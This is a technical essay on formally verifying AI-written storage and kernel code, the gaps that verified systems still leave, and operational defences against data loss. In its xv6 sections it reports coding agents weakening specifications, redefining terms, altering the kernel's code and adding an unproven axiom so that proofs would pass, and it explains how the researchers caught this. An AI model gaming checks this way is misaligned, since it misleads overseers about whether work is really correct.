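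If the code touches data without holding the right lock, the proof gets stuck at that line. The project found a bug this way in `freeproc`, the function that cleans up after a finished process. The function changed the field that records the process's parent while holding the process's own lock, but a different lock protects that field. The proof therefore lacked ownership of the field and could not continue.

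The project found 13 bugs: ten in the kernel, one in the search program grep, one in the existing model of the RISC-V processor, and one in the tool that translates that model for the proof checker Lean. Four of the kernel bugs were in the file system, and two of these could make the kernel halt. One occurred when a program working in a deleted directory used `..` to reach the parent directory, which had also been deleted. The other occurred when a program made so many links to one file that the link count overflowed, and then removed one. A third file-system bug could leave an inode unusable until the next restart.

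The fourth was a partial write that never reached the log. Suppose one block of a file contains 1,024 bytes, all of them the letter A, and a program asks xv6 to overwrite them with the letter B. The new bytes sit in the program's memory across two pages. The first page holds 600 of them, but the second page is not mapped, meaning that the program has no memory at that address. The old code did the following:

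1. It fetched the block into the buffer cache, the kernel's copy of recently used disk blocks.
2. It copied the first 600 bytes from the program into that block.
3. It reached the unmapped page and stopped with an error.
4. It returned the error without passing the changed block to the log.

| Time | Block in the cache | Block on disk | Result of reading the file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the write | 1,024 A | 1,024 A | 1,024 A |
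| After the failed write | 600 B, 424 A | 1,024 A | 600 B, 424 A |
| After the kernel reuses the cache space | Gone | 1,024 A | 1,024 A |

The file therefore reverts at an unpredictable time, without a crash. The program that made the write gets an error, but another program reading the file gets no warning. If a second write to the same block succeeded before then, the log would save the whole block, making the 600 stray bytes permanent.

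A test would reveal this bug only if it passed a bad buffer and then read the file both before and after the kernel reused the cache space. The proof exposed it more directly, because it required every change to a cached disk block to go to the log, and the error path violated that requirement. The repaired code logs the block even when the copy fails. The write still stops partway, but its result no longer depends on the state of the cache.

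Testing had also missed a bug in xv6 because its developers had tested it only on the emulator QEMU, which starts with a memory-management feature switched on. The RISC-V specification leaves that feature off until the kernel enables it, and xv6 never did.

### What the two researchers did

The work took 102 days, including developing the underlying framework. Kaashoek and Zeldovich typed 6,058 prompts, with a median length of 13 words. In many, they just asked an agent to finish the proof of a particular function. In the longer ones, they told an agent which abstraction to use or rejected one it had proposed. They ran up to eight sessions at once. The Claude subscriptions cost less than $3,000 in total, not counting rented machines.

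The agents were good at proving a function correct once it had a clear specification, but poor at inventing the concepts that keep specifications short and at deciding which lock or function should own which data. When the goal was vague, an agent could spend days adding lemmas and cases without getting closer to a proof. The researchers then usually discarded the work and started again with a more precise goal.

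Proving crash safety took three attempts. The agents at first described the file system in terms of bytes on the disk, so the proof of every system call had to cover what recovery would do with that call's writes. The researchers then imposed a strict boundary at the log. Code above the log could treat each change from one disk state to the next as indivisible, and proofs about that code were not allowed to mention recovery. The researchers also required the agents to connect the disk blocks to abstract files and directories. FSCQ, which both researchers had worked on, has a similar boundary.

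Some problems needed less human insight. One agent spent about two days revising a flawed plan for the buffer cache. The researchers then had two other agents criticise the plan, and passed it back and forth about ten times in a few hours, with each round exposing new flaws. The first agent then finished the proof in about two hours.

The result is about 1.6 million lines for the proof checker Rocq. Ordinary tools generated 331,166 of them, including a copy of the compiled kernel, and agents wrote the rest. The kernel-specific part has about 109 lines for each line of xv6, compared with 19 lines of proof per line of code in GoJournal. The ratio is higher partly because the xv6 proof covers individual processor instructions, and partly because the agents often spelled out steps that a human would have left to an automatic search, since this made the proofs faster to check. A full check takes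 81 minutes on 24 cores.

At the rate at which people verified part of BilbyFS, 6,657 lines would have taken about 46 person-months. This project took two people 102 days, which is less than seven person-months even if they did nothing else. The comparison is rough because the projects proved different things. Few teams also have this much experience, and Kaashoek co-wrote xv6. The project shows what agents can do under expert direction, but it is weaker evidence of what they can do for a developer who has never verified anything.

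### Why specifications and proofs are in separate files

Early in the project, a single file held a function's specification, its proof and the definitions they used. An agent stuck on the proof would sometimes change the specification to make it easier to prove, or redefine a term so that the promised result became less useful or even empty. Rocq would accept the new proof, since it did prove the new statement.

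The researchers therefore split the material for each function into four files:

- The specification file states what the function must do.
- The code file describes the function's machine instructions, and a script generates most of it.
- The proof file shows that the instructions meet the specification.
- The link file connects the proof to the proofs of the functions that this one calls.

The split made it clear which files an agent working on a proof should not edit. It also let several agents work in parallel without overwriting each other's changes.

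File names alone can't prevent an agent from weakening a specification, but many such changes break a proof that depends on it. Suppose function F calls function G, and F's proof relies on G returning an unused inode. If an agent removes that guarantee from G's specification, G may become easier to prove, but F's proof fails. The same dependence continues up to the main theorem, so the researchers did not have to check every specification in between.

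The agents could not prove that xv6's function for allocating an inode was correct. In one attempt an agent changed the kernel's code instead, and in another it added an axiom, a statement that Rocq accepts without proof. The researchers caught the code change because the agent had no permission to alter the official xv6 repository. An automatic report of the axioms that the main theorem relies on revealed the added axiom.

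The bug that could lose an inode had made the proof impossible. When xv6 deleted a file, it marked the inode as free before dropping its own reference to it. Another process could reuse the inode in between. If that second process then deleted its new file, the first process's reference would prevent it from freeing the inode, and the first process would not free it either. The agent had tried to work around the bug without recognising it.

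No higher theorem can catch a mistake in the main theorem, so somebody has to read its statement. For a time, the accepted theorem about crash safety was empty because it assumed a fresh disk after every restart. The file-system theorem depends on 4,035 lines of definitions, in addition to the RISC-V processor model. At the review rate of 200 lines an hour, reading those definitions would take about 20 hours, while reading the 1.27 million lines that the agents wrote would take more than 6,000.

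### Repairing the proofs after each recompilation

Because the proof is about the compiled kernel, even a small change to the source can break it in many places. The compiler may choose different instructions, and functions and variables move to new addresses. Kaashoek and Zeldovich doubt that human proof engineers would want to repair the proof after each recompilation.

The proof was updated 26 times to a new version of xv6, and 25 of these updates could be measured. The median update took 35 minutes of agent time and two prompts. The fastest took 2 minutes and the slowest 12.2 hours. The 25 updates took 39.5 hours in total, or 1.8% of the agents' total running time.

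Most of the work was mechanical. The agents wrote scripts to regenerate the instruction files and update the addresses, and replaced fixed addresses with names where they could. In the slowest case, a new check in the source code changed what a function did, so its specification had to change, and most of the kernel's addresses also moved.

A repair time of 35 minutes is encouraging for AI-written storage code, which may change many times a day. But the researchers changed little in xv6 apart from fixing its bugs, so these figures are weak evidence of how much work adding a large feature would take. Changing the specifications was the slowest part of the project. While proving the theorem about `echo`, the researchers repeatedly found that a system call's specification guaranteed too little. Each correction took about an hour and often revealed the next gap.

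## What proofs of storage code leave out

A proof checker examines a mathematical description of a system, so the system itself can still lose data wherever it differs from that description. In the documented cases, the cause was code that the proof did not cover, a specification that required too little, or a wrong model of the disk, network or processor.

### A lost write in FSCQ

One of the 11 new bugs that CrashMonkey found was in FSCQ, even though FSCQ has a machine-checked proof of crash safety. Mohan and colleagues ran only ACE's smallest workloads on it, and this one lost data:

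```
write 4 KB to foo, starting at byte 0
sync
write 4 KB to foo, starting at byte 4,096
fdatasync foo
(crash)
```

fdatasync is a variant of fsync that may skip writing metadata that isn't needed to read the file, such as its modification time. It must still write the file's new length, because without it a program can't read the second 4 KB. After the crash, foo should have been 8 KB long, but FSCQ recovered it at 4 KB.

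Mohan and colleagues traced the loss to an optimisation in the binding that connects FSCQ's Haskell code to C code. The proof did not cover this binding. FSCQ's developers acknowledged the bug and patched it in October 2018 with a change titled "Disable logged writes for crash safety". The title suggests they switched the optimisation off instead of proving it correct.

The bug doesn't contradict FSCQ's theorem, which concerns only the code that Rocq checked. But users run the whole program, including the binding.

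### Sixteen faults in three verified systems

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, searched for such gaps systematically. They examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research systems that keep copies of data on several servers. They read the code and tested it with a fuzzer that repeats network packets, cuts disk writes short and makes system calls fail. They found 16 faults:

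| Location | Faults | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified code between the verified part and the network, disk or clients | 11 | Verdi destroyed its old snapshot before the new one was safely on disk |
| Specification | 2 | IronFleet's specification allowed a server to carry out the same request twice |
| Verification tools | 3 | IronFleet's build tool accepted any program if the prover crashed |

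None of the faults was in the verified protocols, although the researchers searched them for more than eight months. They found 12 protocol bugs in one year of bug reports for four unverified systems. Three of those systems are much larger than the verified ones, and all four have been used far more in practice, so the counts aren't directly comparable. But they suggest that the proofs prevented a kind of mistake that mature systems still contain.

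Verdi was the only one of the three that stored data durably, and it had three disk faults. After every 1,000 operations, it saved a snapshot of its state and shortened its log. It emptied the old snapshot file first, so a crash before the new snapshot was on disk lost the data.

Another fault was in recovery. If Verdi couldn't open the snapshot file, it assumed that no snapshot existed. A temporary error, such as too many open files, could trigger this. The server then answered requests as if the operations in the snapshot had never happened, and after enough new operations it could overwrite the good snapshot, which would make the silent failure irreversible. The third fault made the server crash at every restart if its last log entry was incomplete, but an administrator could fix that by deleting the entry.

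The fault in IronFleet's build tool could have hidden many others. The tool read the verifier's error count but ignored the next message, which reported that the prover had crashed. It therefore built unverified programs, including one that asserted a false statement. IronFleet's package contained incompatible libraries that caused this crash. Fonseca and colleagues recommend regularly running the tools on a program they should reject.

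### 105 million runs of lean-zip

In a more recent case, ten AI agents built lean-zip, an implementation of the zlib compression library, and proved much of it correct in Lean. In 2026, the blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reported a large test of it, run by a Claude agent. The tester removed the theorems and documentation beforehand because the agent might give up early if it knew the code was verified. The agent ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours and completed nearly 106 million runs.

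No memory errors were found in the verified code, but two faults were found elsewhere. One was in the archive parser, which reads ZIP files and has no proofs. The parser took the size of the compressed data from the file's header and tried to allocate that much memory without checking the file's actual size. A 156-byte file whose header listed several exabytes of data made the program run out of memory and stop.

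The other fault was in the Lean runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program uses. To store an array of n bytes, the runtime allocates 24 + n bytes, a sum it computes in 64-bit arithmetic. If n is 2⁶⁴ − 1, the sum wraps around to 23. The program then reads a file into a buffer that is far too small and overwrites the memory next to it. In a storage system, that memory might hold data waiting to be written to disk. The runtime is part of the trusted base, so no proof about lean-zip could have ruled out this fault.

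The clean result for the verified code is encouraging, but the tools mainly detected crashes and memory errors, many of which Lean's type system already prevents without any proof about compression. The test provides less evidence that the compressed output is correct.

lean-zip has a theorem that compressing and then decompressing any data shorter than 1 GB returns the original. This guarantee is useful, but two functions that return their input unchanged would also satisfy it. lean-zip also has proofs about the compression format itself, without which the theorem would allow a compressor that saves no space and produces output no other program can read.

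### Accepted proofs that guarantee little

In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) measured how often a verifier accepts code without a useful specification. They used Claude Opus 4.7 to rerun an earlier project's method for writing verified programs in Dafny. The model made ten attempts at each of the 164 short programming problems in HumanEval, and Dafny accepted 99.1% of the results.

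Of the accepted programs, 94.7% had no postcondition, 3.4% had one that didn't refer to a separate specification, and only 1.9% had one that did. Without a postcondition, Dafny still checks properties such as whether the function terminates, but not whether it returns the right answer. The example in the prompt had no postcondition either, and the model may have followed it. About 93% of the attempts passed the benchmark's basic tests, and those tests, rather than the proofs, suggest that most of the code was right.

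The 1.9% is not the share of meaningful proofs. Vempaty and colleagues point out that a postcondition written directly in the function, such as "the result equals 2x", can be a complete specification on its own. A reference to a separate specification can also be worthless if that specification is true of every result. The 5.3% of programs with any postcondition is a better upper estimate of how many guaranteed something about their result.

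The VCG system rejects a proof if its postconditions don't refer to the specification. In tests on two sets of Rust problems, 124 of 1,080 fully verified programs (11.5%) failed hidden tests in one set, and 229 of 1,545 (14.8%) failed in the other. A weak specification can easily cause such failures. For example, if the specification for finding the largest number in a list requires only that the result is not negative, a function that always returns 0 satisfies it. Some of the failures may have other causes, such as the translation from Dafny to Rust or a mistake in the tests.

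Vempaty and colleagues also checked the specifications of the 1,316 programs in the second set that passed the hidden tests. They checked whether the preconditions were right and whether the postconditions accepted correct outputs and rejected wrong ones. Only 535 programs, or 41%, passed these checks. For the rest, the code seemed correct but the specification did not fully capture the task. If an agent later introduced a fault into that code, the verifier might accept the faulty version too.

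### An fsync that does nothing

A storage specification can be too weak even if it has a crash condition, because doing nothing often leaves the disk in an allowed state. Suppose a program has appended one block to a file and then calls fsync, and no other program is using the file. Let V be the contents that a program would read now, and D the contents that would survive a power failure. A developer might write this specification:

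- **Precondition:** the file is open.
- **Postcondition:** V is unchanged, and fsync returns success or an error.
- **Crash condition:** after recovery, the file contains either the old D or V.

A function that returns success without doing anything satisfies this whole specification, even though the specification seems to exclude corruption and half-finished writes. V doesn't change, and after a crash the file contains the old D.

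The missing requirement is that D = V whenever fsync returns success. Adding it rules out that function but still allows one that always returns an error, so the developer also has to require that fsync return an error only if the drive reported one.

| What the function does | Original specification | With "success means D = V" | With the rule about errors as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, and returns success | Accepted | Rejected | Rejected |
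| Nothing, and returns an error | Accepted | Accepted | Rejected |
| Writes the new block but not the new length, and returns success | Accepted | Rejected | Rejected |
| Writes the block, flushes, writes the length, flushes, and reports any error | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted |

The third function would cause the same symptom as the FSCQ bug. This function would have satisfied the original specification even if the proof had covered every line of FSCQ.

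A developer could arrive at the weak version by following the POSIX standard. Mohan and colleagues note that it allows an fsync that makes nothing durable. Apple's macOS uses this allowance, so programs there must use a separate command, F_FULLFSYNC, to make their data durable.

IronFleet's specification also did not require servers to carry out a repeated request only once. A client that receives no reply may send its request again, so IronFleet's servers recognised repeated requests and did not carry them out a second time. Fonseca and colleagues disabled this feature by changing seven lines, and the new version still passed verification. With that version, a repeated request to add money to an account could add it twice.

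IronFleet's developers already knew that their specification left out the handling of repeated requests. They did not consider this a fault because they thought linearizability, the property they had set out to prove, does not include it, and they added a comment to make this clear. A proof checker cannot determine whether such a specification is too weak, because that depends on what its users expect.

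### A disk or network that breaks the model's rules

Even a complete specification gives no protection if the system runs on hardware that behaves differently from the model. Chapar's algorithms assumed a reliable network, but its servers exchanged updates using UDP, a protocol that can lose, repeat or reorder messages. Fonseca and colleagues showed how this could bring back old data:

1. A client sets a value to "NA" and then to "Request".
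2. The network delivers the first update a second time.
3. The receiving server applies it again, so the value goes back to "NA".

If the network repeats a packet, a Chapar user can lose an update. Another client then reads the old value, and no component reports an error. Chapar's developers replied, correctly, that the guarantee holds if the network behaves as the model requires, but the model excludes repeated packets.

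Wrong assumptions about a disk can have similar results. FSCQ's proof assumes that a block write is indivisible, although drives guarantee this only for each sector. Suppose a log's header fills a 4 KB block, with the number of entries in the first sector and some of their addresses in the second. If the power fails after the drive has written only the first sector, the header combines the new count with old addresses. Recovery could then copy new data over an unrelated file. A proof checker would accept the log as safe because the model does not include this crash state. The xv6 proof does not assume that block writes are indivisible.

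The correct fsync in the table also depends on the model. If the modelled disk has no volatile cache, a developer could remove both flushes and the proof would still succeed. PostgreSQL's developers made a similar mistake about the kernel's fsync. Even an established model can be wrong. The xv6 project's proof exposed an error in the existing RISC-V processor model.

Developers can test these assumptions separately from the verified code. Fonseca and colleagues linked small test programs directly to Verdi's unverified code and checked the properties that the proof relied on, such as whether the log was intact after recovery. These and their other tests detected 13 of the 16 faults. They had little code to test because nearly all the faults were in interface components, which typically had only a few hundred lines.

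### How well models write specifications

Developers who have AI agents write the code and the proof may want them to write the specification too. In the xv6 project, agents sometimes weakened a specification when they couldn't otherwise finish a proof. Several studies have instead tested how well models write specifications when that is the assigned task.

*OSVBench* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can write specifications for Hyperkernel, a small verified kernel with an automatic verifier. In each of 245 tasks, a model receives a description of a system call and C code for it, which may contain bugs, and must specify what the call should do. The researchers then run the verifier on several versions of the kernel with known bugs. The model's specification counts as correct only if it leads to the same verdicts as an expert's on every version.

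The best of the 12 models tested, Doubao-1.5-pro, succeeded on 55% of the tasks. It did better when the C code was correct (63%) than when the code contained bugs (41% to 53%, depending on the kind of bug). This is a concern if a model writes a specification from existing code, since a specification that copies a bug in the code won't expose it.

Newer models can do much better with help. In *BODHI*, Chang and Li (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 a 519-line guide to translating Hyperkernel's C code into specifications, and the model scored 96.7%. But they based the guide on the benchmark's correct specifications and on another model's mistakes on the same tasks. A developer of a new file system would have no such correct specifications to draw on. The result shows that a strong model can apply known conventions reliably, but it is weaker evidence that the model can work out what a new system should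 guarantee.

In *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast*, Fan, Tran and colleagues (2026) started with requirements in plain language. They asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o to add everything that VeriFast, a verifier for C, needs to check 303 functions. Only 31% of the results passed the verifier, but these are older models, so that rate is out of date.

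When the models started from a plain-language description of a function, they produced a contract (the function's preconditions and postconditions) weaker than the description in 114 of 909 cases, or 13%. When they started from a formal contract, they weakened it in only 2 of 1,818 cases. Most of the danger therefore seems to lie in translating English requirements into formal ones.

AI models can also write specifications that don't match the real system. In the SysMoBench benchmark, leading models worked from the source code of 11 real systems to write specifications in TLA+, a language for describing concurrent and distributed systems. The benchmark's developers report the results in an article published by SIGOPS, an association for operating-systems researchers. Nearly all of the specifications had valid syntax, but on average they scored only about 46% when compared with recorded runs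 of the real systems, and 41% on the properties that the systems should satisfy.

The models often reproduced a textbook version of an algorithm. In ZooKeeper, a widely used coordination service, a server's new vote replaces its old one. Claude Sonnet's specification kept both, so it could count votes that the real system had discarded. A proof based on this specification would not apply to ZooKeeper as it actually runs.

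The same team's specialised agent, Specula, now gets full scores on both measures, which is a large improvement. But the recorded runs can't be used to check code that never ran. An accurate description of the real system also includes any bugs in its code, so it may differ from a description of what the system should do.

### Checks that can expose a weak specification

A developer can test a specification against examples before anyone tries to prove the code. Vempaty and colleagues did this by turning the postcondition into a small program that accepts or rejects a given result. For fsync, the program should accept a crash after a successful call followed by recovery of the new contents, and reject the same crash followed by recovery of the old contents. The weak specification above accepts both, which reveals the problem. Bug reports from crash testing are a good source of examples that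 should be rejected, since each one records a workload and a result that should not have occurred. The check covers only situations that somebody has thought of or encountered.

Developers can find other omissions by seeding faults, which means deliberately breaking the code and running the verifier again. If the broken version passes, either the specification or the model of the drive is too weak. For example, removing a flush tests whether the specification requires durability and whether the model accounts for the drive's cache.

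Fonseca and colleagues built a tool that does this for Dafny by disabling conditions, updates and whole statements at random. It rediscovered the gap in IronFleet's specification, but the search could be slow, partly because IronFleet describes its behaviour in two layers and changes to one had to match changes to the other. The search took an average of 18, 377 or 8,015 attempts, depending on the function.

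A rejected version is harder to interpret when the proof is written out step by step, as in Rocq, because the changed code may break the old proof even though the specification still allows the fault. An AI agent could try to repair the proof. A successful repair would show that the specification permits the fault, but a failed attempt would be inconclusive because the agent may have missed a valid proof.

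Proving consequences of the specification also helps. Fonseca and colleagues combined IronFleet's specification with that of a simple counter and proved that a single request could move the counter to any value. This unwanted result exposed the missing rule about repeated requests. For a file system, a developer could try to prove that a program which writes a file, calls fsync successfully and restarts after a crash will read the new contents. This proof is impossible with the weak fsync specification.

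These checks work best if the person or AI model choosing the examples did not write the specification. Verified code can violate its intended behaviour only if a mistake in the code coincides with a gap in the specification, the tools or the formal model. Independent authors make that less likely. An AI model that writes the code, the specification and the examples may repeat the same misunderstanding of fsync in all three.

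### Whether a specification is easier to review

Supporters of verification often reply that people can review the specification because it is much shorter than the code. This is true for some systems, such as Yxv6, whose specification is a sixth as long as its code. The advantage is smaller for xv6, where reading the definitions behind the file-system theorem would take about 20 hours, not counting the processor model, compared with about 33 hours for the whole kernel.

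In the VeriFast study, the verified programs had an average of 81 lines of specification for 43 lines of code. Much of the specification is hints that help the verifier find the proof, and a reviewer can skip them. The rest, which is the contracts and the definitions they use, may be quite short, but the reviewer has to know which lines matter.

Short specifications can also be hard to judge. Two of the VeriFast researchers independently compared each contract with the original requirement. Their agreement was only 0.38, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. They reached 0.73 when judging whether a model had changed what the code did. Many of the disagreements came from ambiguous plain-language descriptions, and most storage requirements also start in plain language.

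A missing requirement in a specification is as hard to notice as a missing flush in code, because every line that is present may be correct. Fonseca and colleagues did not at first see that IronFleet's specification allowed repeated requests. A reviewer of the weak fsync specification would need to work out what a successful return should guarantee, and then notice that the specification does not include it.

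A specification can stay the same while the code changes, which may matter more than the specification's length. Over the 26 updates to the xv6 proof, someone who had already checked the definitions behind the main theorem would have needed to reread only the ones that changed.

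## Detecting and undoing damage after release

Even verified code can contain a fault that passes every check and reaches users. Operators can recover the data it damages if they notice the damage while a correct copy still exists. They can therefore reduce the harm by finding damage sooner and keeping good copies longer.

### Detection must come before the backups expire

The operator can recover everything that was once backed up correctly if they keep backups for longer than the time from the first damage to its detection.

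Damage can go unnoticed for a long time after a release. Google's *Data Integrity*, a book chapter on how the company protects user data, draws on 19 recovery efforts. The most common losses that users could see came from software bugs that deleted data or broke the links between records. In the hardest cases, the damage was discovered weeks to months after the release. Google also says it learns of most data-integrity problems and account hijackings within 60 days, so some presumably take longer.

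Suppose a database rewrites 1,000 old records a second while it reorganises its files, and a new release corrupts one in every million records it rewrites. At 86.4 million rewrites a day, it damages about 86 records daily. The team discovers the fault after 45 days but keeps daily backups for only 30 days.

On the day of discovery, the oldest backup dates from day 15. It holds good copies of the 30 × 86.4 = 2,592 records that the fault damaged after that day. The records damaged earlier are corrupt in every remaining backup, so the team permanently loses those 15 × 86.4 = 1,296 records. If the system rewrites w records a day, the fault corrupts a share p of them, the team discovers it on day D, and backups are kept for R days, the permanent loss is w × p × (D − R) records when D is greater than R, and zero otherwise.

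The loss is worse if the fault corrupts new records as they arrive, because no backup ever held a good copy. The team then loses all 3,888 (45 × 86.4), unless the sender still has the data.

| Time to detection | Backups kept for | Loss if the fault damages old records | Loss if the fault damages new records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 days | 30 days | 1,296 | 3,888 |
| 45 days | 60 days | 0 | 3,888 |
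| 1 day | 30 days | 0 | 86 |

Faster detection helps with both kinds of record, but longer retention helps only with old ones. The figures also hold only if the team stops deleting backups on the day of discovery. If automatic deletion continues during a week-long investigation, another 605 old records become unrecoverable.

On 6 February 2012, Google Music first ran a redesigned program for removing deleted tracks. A user reported skipped songs on 6 March, and engineers then found that the program had wrongly removed about 600,000 audio tracks belonging to 21,000 users. Google found 436,223 of them on backup tapes, but the program had deleted about 161,000 before they were backed up. Most of those were purchased or promotional tracks, and the store still had the originals. For the rest, Google had to instruct the software on users' devices to upload the files again.

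### End-to-end checksums and scrubbing

The program that creates the data computes an end-to-end checksum, and the program that later reads the data checks it against that checksum. The storage system never recomputes the checksum, so a mismatch can expose damage from any layer in between, including the storage code. In the OpenZFS case, the file system's own checksums were valid, but comparing checksums of the original file and the finished copy would have revealed the difference.

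A record's checksum can't detect data that was already wrong when the program computed the checksum. It also can't detect a missing record, or an old version stored with its matching old checksum. To detect missing or old records, the program reading the data needs a separate list of the records that should exist and their current checksums.

A checksum also detects damage only when something reads the data. Scrubbing therefore reads stored data regularly to check it, and can rebuild a sector from other disks if it finds a mismatch. StorageMojo's *Latent sector errors in disk drives* (2008) reports that scrubbing found more than 60% of latent sector errors in the drives it discusses. These errors are unreadable sectors that nobody has yet tried to use.

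Dropbox's *Pocket watch* (2016) reports that the company's storage system checks each disk in full every one to two weeks, and checks recently changed areas more often. AWS's *Twenty years of Amazon S3 and building what's next* (2026) reports that S3 has programs that continuously inspect every byte and start repairs.

The length of a sweep limits D for the faults that scrubbing can detect, so a sweep should take much less time than R. Sweeping that fast takes a lot of hardware. One process reading 700 petabytes at 300 MB a second, an example from Google, would need more than 70 years. A thousand processes would need 27 days, which leaves only three days to act before a 30-day backup expires.

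### Checking what the data should contain

Some operators also run validators to catch wrong data that has a valid checksum. These programs check whether stored data obeys rules about its meaning. Google Drive's validators compare folder listings with file contents and repair any mismatch. Gmail runs most of its validators daily, and its developers expect to detect within 24 hours faults that make stored data inconsistent.

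Dropbox goes through its index of hundreds of billions of blocks at about a million blocks a second, checking whether the storage machines hold each block. It aims to finish a pass every week. Its verification programs together accounted for more than half of the workload on its disks and databases.

A validator finds only violations of the rules someone has written. Rules that are too strict fail after harmless changes, and Google has seen engineers abandon validation for that reason. Whoever writes a validator may also share the storage developer's misunderstanding. To avoid this, Dropbox had someone outside the storage project write a program that samples 1% of new blocks and tries to read them back after a minute, an hour, a day, a week and a month.

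A verifier that never reports a problem may be broken. A Dropbox engineer tested for this by secretly flipping bits, shortening files and inserting random data in a test cluster. The verifiers quickly found every error except two, which the storage system had already repaired.

### Snapshots, backups and delayed deletion

A snapshot lets an operator quickly undo damage from an application, such as records overwritten by mistake. It offers less protection against a fault in the file system, because the same code manages both the snapshot and the live data. A backup on different hardware and software can survive such a fault, but it takes longer to make and restore, and it lacks the most recent changes.

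In February 2011, Gmail lost a significant amount of user data that it could not restore from its internal copies. High Scalability's *Disk Backup for Speed, Tape Backup to Save Your Bacon* links the loss to a software update. Google restored the data from tape backups, which did not depend on Gmail's own redundancy.

Backups can fail too. For the Google Music recovery, the team requested 5,337 tapes, but a contractor left out 1,862 and another 17 were bad. The team recovered the files anyway, because it had stored redundant data on other tapes and had rehearsed a large restore a few weeks earlier. Google recommends testing complete restores automatically and continuously, since a backup job can report success even when the backup can't be restored.

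Delayed deletion protects data that has not reached a backup. The system hides a deleted item but keeps its contents, commonly for 15 to 60 days. Google found that its most devastating sudden deletions came from developers working on deletion code without knowing the existing system. A coding agent that has read only part of a repository could easily make the same mistake. Google advises building the delay into the storage interface, where new application code can't easily bypass it.

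Dropbox also delays deleting the old copy when its storage software moves data between machines. The old copy goes into a trash area, where a separate program checks that every block has either reached its new location or been marked for deletion. The copy then stays for one more day in case the checking program is wrong. This catches premature deletion, but it can't help if the index used for the check stays wrong beyond that extra day. It also doesn't protect data that a program overwrites in place.

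### Running new code beside old code

In parallel running, the operator sends each request to both the old and new versions, returns the old version's answer to the user and compares the two answers. Unlike pre-release tests against a reference model, parallel running uses real requests and data that may have accumulated over years, so it can catch wrong answers that nobody thought to test for.

Running the old and new versions side by side and comparing their results misses faults that both versions share, damage to data that nobody reads during the trial, and crash-consistency bugs if no machine loses power. The two versions must also store their data separately, or the new one could damage the old one's copy. The comparison needs rules to allow for harmless differences, such as timestamps or the order of a list.

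Dropbox tested releases on a trial cluster that held a copy of tens of petabytes of its production data and answered live requests. If something went wrong, the production system answered instead. Dropbox ran its verifiers on the trial cluster for at least a week before approving a release.

It then released the code to one storage zone at a time, aiming to check the full index before moving to the next zone. A staged release limits how much data a fault can reach, but each stage can reveal only faults that happen often enough to occur during that stage and are visible enough to notice. In the example database, 1% of the traffic produces about 6 million rewrites in a week. If a fault corrupts one rewrite in a million, the chance of at least one damaged record in that week is 99.8%, but if it corrupts one in a billion, the chance is 0.6%.

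The Google Music program also worked in stages, removing a track's metadata first and its audio later. Waiting between stages didn't help, because nobody noticed the missing metadata and the team let the second stage go ahead.

### Read-only use and a way back

A new file-system driver can start with read-only access to an existing volume. Its developers can compare every file it reads with the same file read by an established driver, which would expose mistakes in reading the disk format. This would have been a useful first step for the AI-written OpenBSD driver, though it would not have tested writes, fsync or recovery.

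Mounting a volume read-only doesn't always prevent writes to it. Linux's ext4 driver normally still replays the journal unless the user adds the `noload` option. If a new driver did the same, faulty replay code could damage files, so it is safer to use a copy of the volume or make the device itself read-only.

Once the new code starts writing, the operator can return to the old version only if the old version understands what is on the disk. File systems record the format features that a volume uses in flags. Ext4 has three kinds, which tell a driver what to do if it doesn't recognise a feature:

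- With a compatible feature, the driver may read and write the volume normally.
- With a read-only compatible feature, it may only read the volume.
- With an incompatible feature, it must refuse to mount the volume.

Developers can release new code with the new format switched off, then enable it after the code has run safely for some time. Until then, going back only requires reinstalling the old version. Going back afterwards may require the operator to convert the volume or restore a backup. Format flags prevent old code from misreading a new format, but they can't repair data that faulty code has already written or detect a faulty version that sets the wrong flag.

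A storage system can stay compatible with old data even after its code is extensively rewritten. AWS says that since 2006 it has replaced all the code that handles an S3 request, and that customers can still read the objects they stored that year.

### Why replicas can fail together

Suppose each of three copies has a 1 in 1,000 chance of damage. If the failures are independent, the chance of losing all three is 1 in a billion. If all three machines run the same faulty code on the same input, that chance may be 1 in 1,000.

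Dropbox used disk failure rates and repair times to calculate a 99.9999999999999999999999999% chance that a block would survive. The company warned against trusting that figure because it leaves out software bugs, operator mistakes and disasters. Replication can also spread damage, because a system that keeps its copies identical will repeat a mistaken deletion on every copy.

Replicas don't always protect data from a fault on a single machine. *Redundancy Does Not Imply Fault Tolerance* (2017) examined eight distributed storage systems, including Cassandra, Redis and ZooKeeper. A single file-system fault could lose or corrupt data, and most of the systems did not consistently use the copies on other machines to recover.

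Different implementations can protect against a bug that occurs in only one of them. Bairavasundaram, Sundararaman and colleagues built EnvyFS, which stores files through several existing file systems, such as ext3, ReiserFS and JFS, and accepts the result that most of them return. They found that this could make storage significantly slower and take up significantly more space. The file systems also share the layer that compares their results, so a fault there can affect every copy.

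Two implementations are enough to detect a disagreement, but not to determine which is right. If both give the same wrong answer, the error goes undetected, so the benefit depends on how often they fail together.

### The Knight and Leveson experiment, repeated with coding agents

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested this with human programmers. Students at two universities, working separately, wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They all used the same specification, and each version had to pass 200 tests. Knight and Leveson then ran every version on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program.

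Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents, using 23 models and three programming languages.

| | Human programmers, 1986 | Coding agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Versions that passed the first 200 tests | 27 | 48 |
| Versions with no failure in a million tests | 6 | 27 |
| Tests on which two or more versions would fail if failures were independent | About 126 | About 115 |
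| Tests on which two or more versions did fail | 1,255 | 429 |

Programs that people wrote separately therefore failed together about ten times as often as they would have if their failures were independent, and the agents' programs nearly four times as often. In the 1986 experiment, about half of the faults occurred in more than one program. For example, four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, and rounding makes the results wrong in borderline cases. Several agents computed the circle through three points when the specification required the smallest circle that contains them.

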